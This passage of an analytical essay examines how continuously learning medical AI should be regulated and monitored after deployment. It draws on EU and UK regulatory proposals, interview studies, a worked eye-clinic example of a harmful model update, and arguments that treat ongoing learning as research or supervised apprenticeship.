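In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar remedy, with amendments that would add PCCPs to the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Freyer and colleagues welcome this, but object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and that these are often impossible to predict for innovative products. They add that in the United States a plan's flexibility has depended on what the regulator is willing to accept.

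Their main criticism is that the proposal does not reconsider how the law handles continuous learning. The proposal also leaves out AI agents that consult databases other people keep updating. An agent that searches PubMed, the index of medical research, might recommend a different treatment next month because someone has published a new trial. The manufacturer could describe the search procedure in a plan, but not the papers the agent will find.

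The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers and regulators test new products together under agreed conditions. Freyer and colleagues see these as a suitable place to try adaptive algorithms, but sandboxes are temporary and cannot authorise a product for general sale. Even after a successful trial, the manufacturer could not market the product unless lawmakers used the results to change the rules.

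Freyer and colleagues are right about the gap, but it is less clear that regulators should fill it now. An assessor can't judge the safety of a change that nobody can describe, and Freyer and colleagues don't offer a way to do so. They ask the Commission to define what evidence and monitoring a change outside an agreed plan would need, and what should trigger reassessment, but they make no specific recommendation for open-ended learning itself. The European Parliament and Council have not yet adopted the reform, which Freyer and colleagues expect in 2027 or 2028 if it passes, so there is still time to add one.

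## Who should monitor a system that keeps changing

If regulators cannot assess every change in advance, someone has to monitor how the changes affect patients. Aquino and colleagues conclude that this will take "high-level coordination" among device regulators, professional accreditation agencies, professional medical organisations and healthcare providers. They propose keeping existing safety protocols and adding governance mechanisms that account for the different roles in monitoring, evaluating and overseeing adaptive changes.

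There is a good case for involving all of these organisations, because each controls something the others don't. A regulator can act against a product nationally but does not see patients. Hospitals do, but they don't have the model's training data. A professional college can advise doctors how far to rely on a program. But the abstract does not include a way to divide the work among them, and the competing interests the study found could make that hard to agree on.

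Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) describe some of these interests in another interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. They spoke to 21 experts, nearly all in the United States. Almost all of them knew that models deteriorate, yet few of their institutions had invested in structured monitoring. One informaticist said that colleagues would admit the problems if pressed, then add, "I don't want to be left behind." Owens and colleagues also suspect a legal motive for not monitoring. Institutions are not always liable for harm they say they never knew about, so a hospital that monitors its software closely may be creating evidence against itself.

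### One harmful update

A hypothetical eye clinic shows how the work of monitoring might be divided. The clinic uses a program to screen 500 people with diabetes a month, of whom 40 have retinopathy. The program refers 36 of those 40, along with 46 healthy people. The manufacturer releases a retrained version that has passed its acceptance test but does badly on photographs from this clinic's old camera. The new version still refers 46 healthy people but only 28 of the 40 with retinopathy, so 12 people with the disease get an all-clear each month instead of 4.

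The clinic's ophthalmologist is unlikely to notice, because she sees only the patients the program refers. Referrals fall from 82 a month to 74, within the usual monthly variation. The missed patients may feel well for years. In *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this delay in learning the true diagnosis "ground truth lag". It limits any monitoring that relies on patients' outcomes.

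The clinic could ask a specialist to reread 100 of the cleared photographs each month. After three months she would have found about 8 missed cases when she would normally expect 3, which should raise suspicion. By then the new version would have missed 24 more patients than the old one. A quicker method is to run both versions on the same photographs and have the specialist read only those on which they disagree. In the first month she would find at least 8 patients whom the old version would have referred. But the clinic can do this only if the manufacturer keeps the old version running.

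Finding the cause also takes information from both the clinic and the manufacturer. The clinic has the photographs and some of the later diagnoses, and the manufacturer knows which cameras it tested and whether other hospitals have complained.

The power to stop the harm is also divided. The ophthalmologist can overrule a result she sees, but nobody shows her the cases the program misses. The hospital can stop using the program if it has enough staff to read 500 photographs a month. Only the manufacturer can restore the old version, and if every hospital uses the same server, doing so might harm patients at hospitals where the new version works better. The sponsor, which answers to the TGA for the product, must report serious harm once it learns of it, but that may take a long time if clinic staff blame each missed case on a poor photograph.

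Few hospitals seem to look this closely. The chief medical informatics officer of a large American academic centre told Owens and colleagues that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the team began with annual checks. With annual checks, the eye clinic could miss 96 additional cases before the next one. Another participant remembered a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to query the data. That system may not have used AI, but the story suggests that hospitals can overlook even persistent errors.

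Some teams do better. One informaticist described measuring drift against thresholds that allow for seasonal and weekly patterns, and trying to retrain the model when drift exceeds them. But Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions. Smaller hospitals probably have less money and expertise, so maintenance across hospitals in general may be worse.

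*Who moved my scan?*, the article on early adopters, describes doctors becoming the "AI's QA testers". They work out where a program is reliable and where its factory settings make it raise too many alarms, while vendors appoint "champions" among hospital staff to help fit it to local needs. This informal testing is useful, but it is more likely to pick up false alarms, which doctors soon tire of, than missed cases, which trigger no alarm. The article recommends shared data registries, through which vendors, hospitals, patient groups and independent auditors would monitor performance together. A registry could reveal the camera fault sooner by combining results from every clinic with the same camera.

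### Which public body should be in charge

The Medical Republic's *Tensions over responsibility for AI guard rails* reports that witnesses at an Australian Senate inquiry into AI disagreed about who should evaluate these products after deployment. Enrico Coiera, who directs the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, described the TGA as "essentially pre-market". He suggested that later surveillance might belong with accreditation, under a body such as the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care. Michael Bonning of the Australian Medical Association said that the law already gives the TGA authority over therapeutic goods, and that it would be hard to remove only some software from its role.

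The alliance also proposed a National AI in Healthcare Council in its policy roadmap. Coiera said that many organisations had partial responsibility and did not always talk to each other, so the council would bring them together "without creating something large and complex". This is close to the coordination that Aquino and colleagues want, but a council that only holds meetings would not have found the fault at the eye clinic.

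Coiera understates the TGA's role after approval, because the agency can demand test results and act on reported problems. He is right that its power is mainly over companies, while a fault that depends on a clinic's camera or patients appears first in the clinic. The TGA could therefore remain responsible for the product, and hospital accreditation could require evidence that each service checks it locally. In 2025 the TGA itself questioned whether real-time monitoring was practical, which strengthens the case for local checks.

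Britain has gone further. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported in September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its recommendations, summarised in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), include continuous real-world monitoring throughout a device's working life and stronger enforcement powers for the agency.

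The commission also proposed a "shared-responsibility model", according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article on the health technology news site HTN. When a manufacturer sells to a healthcare provider, their contract should set out each party's risk controls and regulatory commitments. One aim is to spare frontline staff "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Manufacturers would also have a way to report deteriorating performance and emerging risks. At the eye clinic, such a contract could require the manufacturer to keep the old version available for comparison and the hospital to reread a sample of cleared photographs.

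### Continuous learning as medical research

Some bioethicists would first ask whether a hospital that lets a model learn from its patients is doing research on them. Their argument relies on the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the 1970s, which distinguishes clinical practice from research. Clinical practice aims to benefit the individual patient, while research tests a hypothesis or contributes to general knowledge.

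They reason that initially training a model on patient data is research, and that continuous learning is essentially the same process continued after release. A patient at the eye clinic would usually get the same benefit from a copy that did not learn from her photograph. The learning is therefore meant to benefit future patients, and she is a research subject as well as a patient.

This gives people who aren't involved in her care an interest in her treatment. A manufacturer whose product improves with use might encourage doctors to use it on patients who don't need it, especially those with rare conditions, whose data is most valuable. Patients might undergo extra tests to supply the model with correct answers. Even an improvement carries some risk, because doctors who learned how the old version behaved may trust the new one too much or too little.

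The argument has an exception for a device that learns only for the person using it, such as an implant that gets better at predicting one patient's seizures. The exception no longer applies if the manufacturer uses what the implant has learned to improve other people's devices.

If the use of a continuously learning program counts as research, an ethics committee would have to review it, and patients would normally have to give written consent. Diagnostic services often have no formal consent procedure, so adding one could make some products uneconomic. A committee could waive consent or accept oral consent when the risk is low. It would have more trouble approving a shared model whose updates help most patients but make care worse for a minority, because it would be asking some people to take part in research likely to harm patients like themselves. One compromise is to let a limited number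 of devices learn under research rules and release the results to the other devices later.

One objection is that hospitals constantly learn from their own patients by auditing results and changing procedures, and often classify this work as quality improvement, which has lighter oversight. The bioethicists accept that this label is more plausible when a copy of the system learns from only one site to improve care there. But they reply that most learning models produce knowledge for use elsewhere, and that even local learning can expose patients to risk.

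The argument is most persuasive about purpose and consent. Its appeal to the similarity between initial training and later learning is weaker, because a hospital can analyse the same records in the same way for an audit or for a study. It also does not give a regulator a way to judge when an updated model is accurate enough to use, as its proponents concede. The UK's research regulator has not settled when AI-related activities count as research either. In *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the Health Research Authority reports that it asked the commission for more clarity on this question.

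Like Aquino and colleagues, the bioethicists think approving a device is not enough. But they would rely on existing research rules instead of new mechanisms, and on ethics committees, which Aquino and colleagues do not include in their list of organisations. Their approach has a practical advantage, because a research project normally has a named investigator who is responsible for it.

### The program as a supervised trainee

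Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (BIDMC), replied to this argument with an apprenticeship model for adaptive systems. According to BIDMC's summary, he defends comparing machines to people on the grounds that both are fallible and biased, and both adapt constantly as healthcare changes.

The best argument for this is that trainees already treat patients under supervision. A supervisor checks nearly everything a new trainee does and allows more independence as the trainee proves competent. The eye clinic could supervise its program the same way. A specialist would read every photograph at first, then a sample, and would return to reading all of them after a substantial update. Unlike a PCCP, this approach does not require anyone to predict what the model will learn.

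The UK commission's plan for staged authorisation is similar. The MHRA compares it to the L-plates on a learner driver's car, because new models would work under close supervision and tight limits before receiving fuller authorisation. But the regulator would decide when a model had passed, whereas in an apprenticeship senior clinicians largely make that judgment.

However, restricting a program to easier work is not always safe. *Who moved my scan?* describes ChestLink, a program that received European certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a doctor, but only for healthy patients. This resembles giving a trainee the simple cases. But when such a program makes a mistake, it clears someone who is ill, which is the error doctors are least likely to see. The article argues that it would have been better to let ChestLink learn from all cases under clinicians' supervision, to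 compare the benefits with the risks.

Supervision also takes time that the software was supposed to save. Weiss's proposal fits part of the coordination plan, because professional organisations and accreditation agencies could set standards for supervision. Unlike the plan, it makes the clinical supervisor central, even though a supervisor at one hospital cannot see a fault developing at another or repair the model.

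### When everyone is responsible

The main objection to coordination is that if many organisations share responsibility, none of them may have to answer for a failure. After the harmful update, the manufacturer could point to the acceptance test, the hospital to the manufacturer's instructions, and the regulator to the plan it had approved, and all three might be telling the truth. Owens and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum" of this kind, in which several professions are involved but nobody takes responsibility for maintenance. Lee and colleagues attribute gaps in responsibility partly to control being spread among developers, vendors, institutions and regulators, although their remedy includes "distributed accountability".

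The best reply is that organisations can share the work while each task has one owner. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body takes this position in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). It says AI safety is not the job of any one organisation, but supports a framework with clear lines of accountability. At the eye clinic, the hospital would be responsible for rereading the sample, the manufacturer for investigating the result, and the regulator for acting if the manufacturer does not.

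Assigning the tasks will not be enough if the parties would rather not do them. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, a systematic review of interview studies and similar research, found that stakeholders saw a need for long-term collaboration but had disincentives strong enough that someone might have to enforce it. If hospitals can escape liability by not monitoring a system, the law needs to penalise them for that. The UK commission recommended fines for manufacturers that break the rules and asked health departments to ensure that patients have redress for substandard care. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this is too recent to show whether the approach works.

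Monitoring is hardest at small hospitals. A legal expert told Owens and colleagues that a model watched closely at a large academic centre might break at a community clinic in southern Idaho without anyone noticing. The BMJ editorial *Regulating AI in healthcare* raises a related doubt about whether regulators can keep up as the NHS moves from pilots to system-wide use. A contract can require a small clinic to reread photographs even if the clinic has no specialist to do it. The manufacturer is better placed to pay for that work, because it has both versions of the model and earns money from every clinic that uses them.
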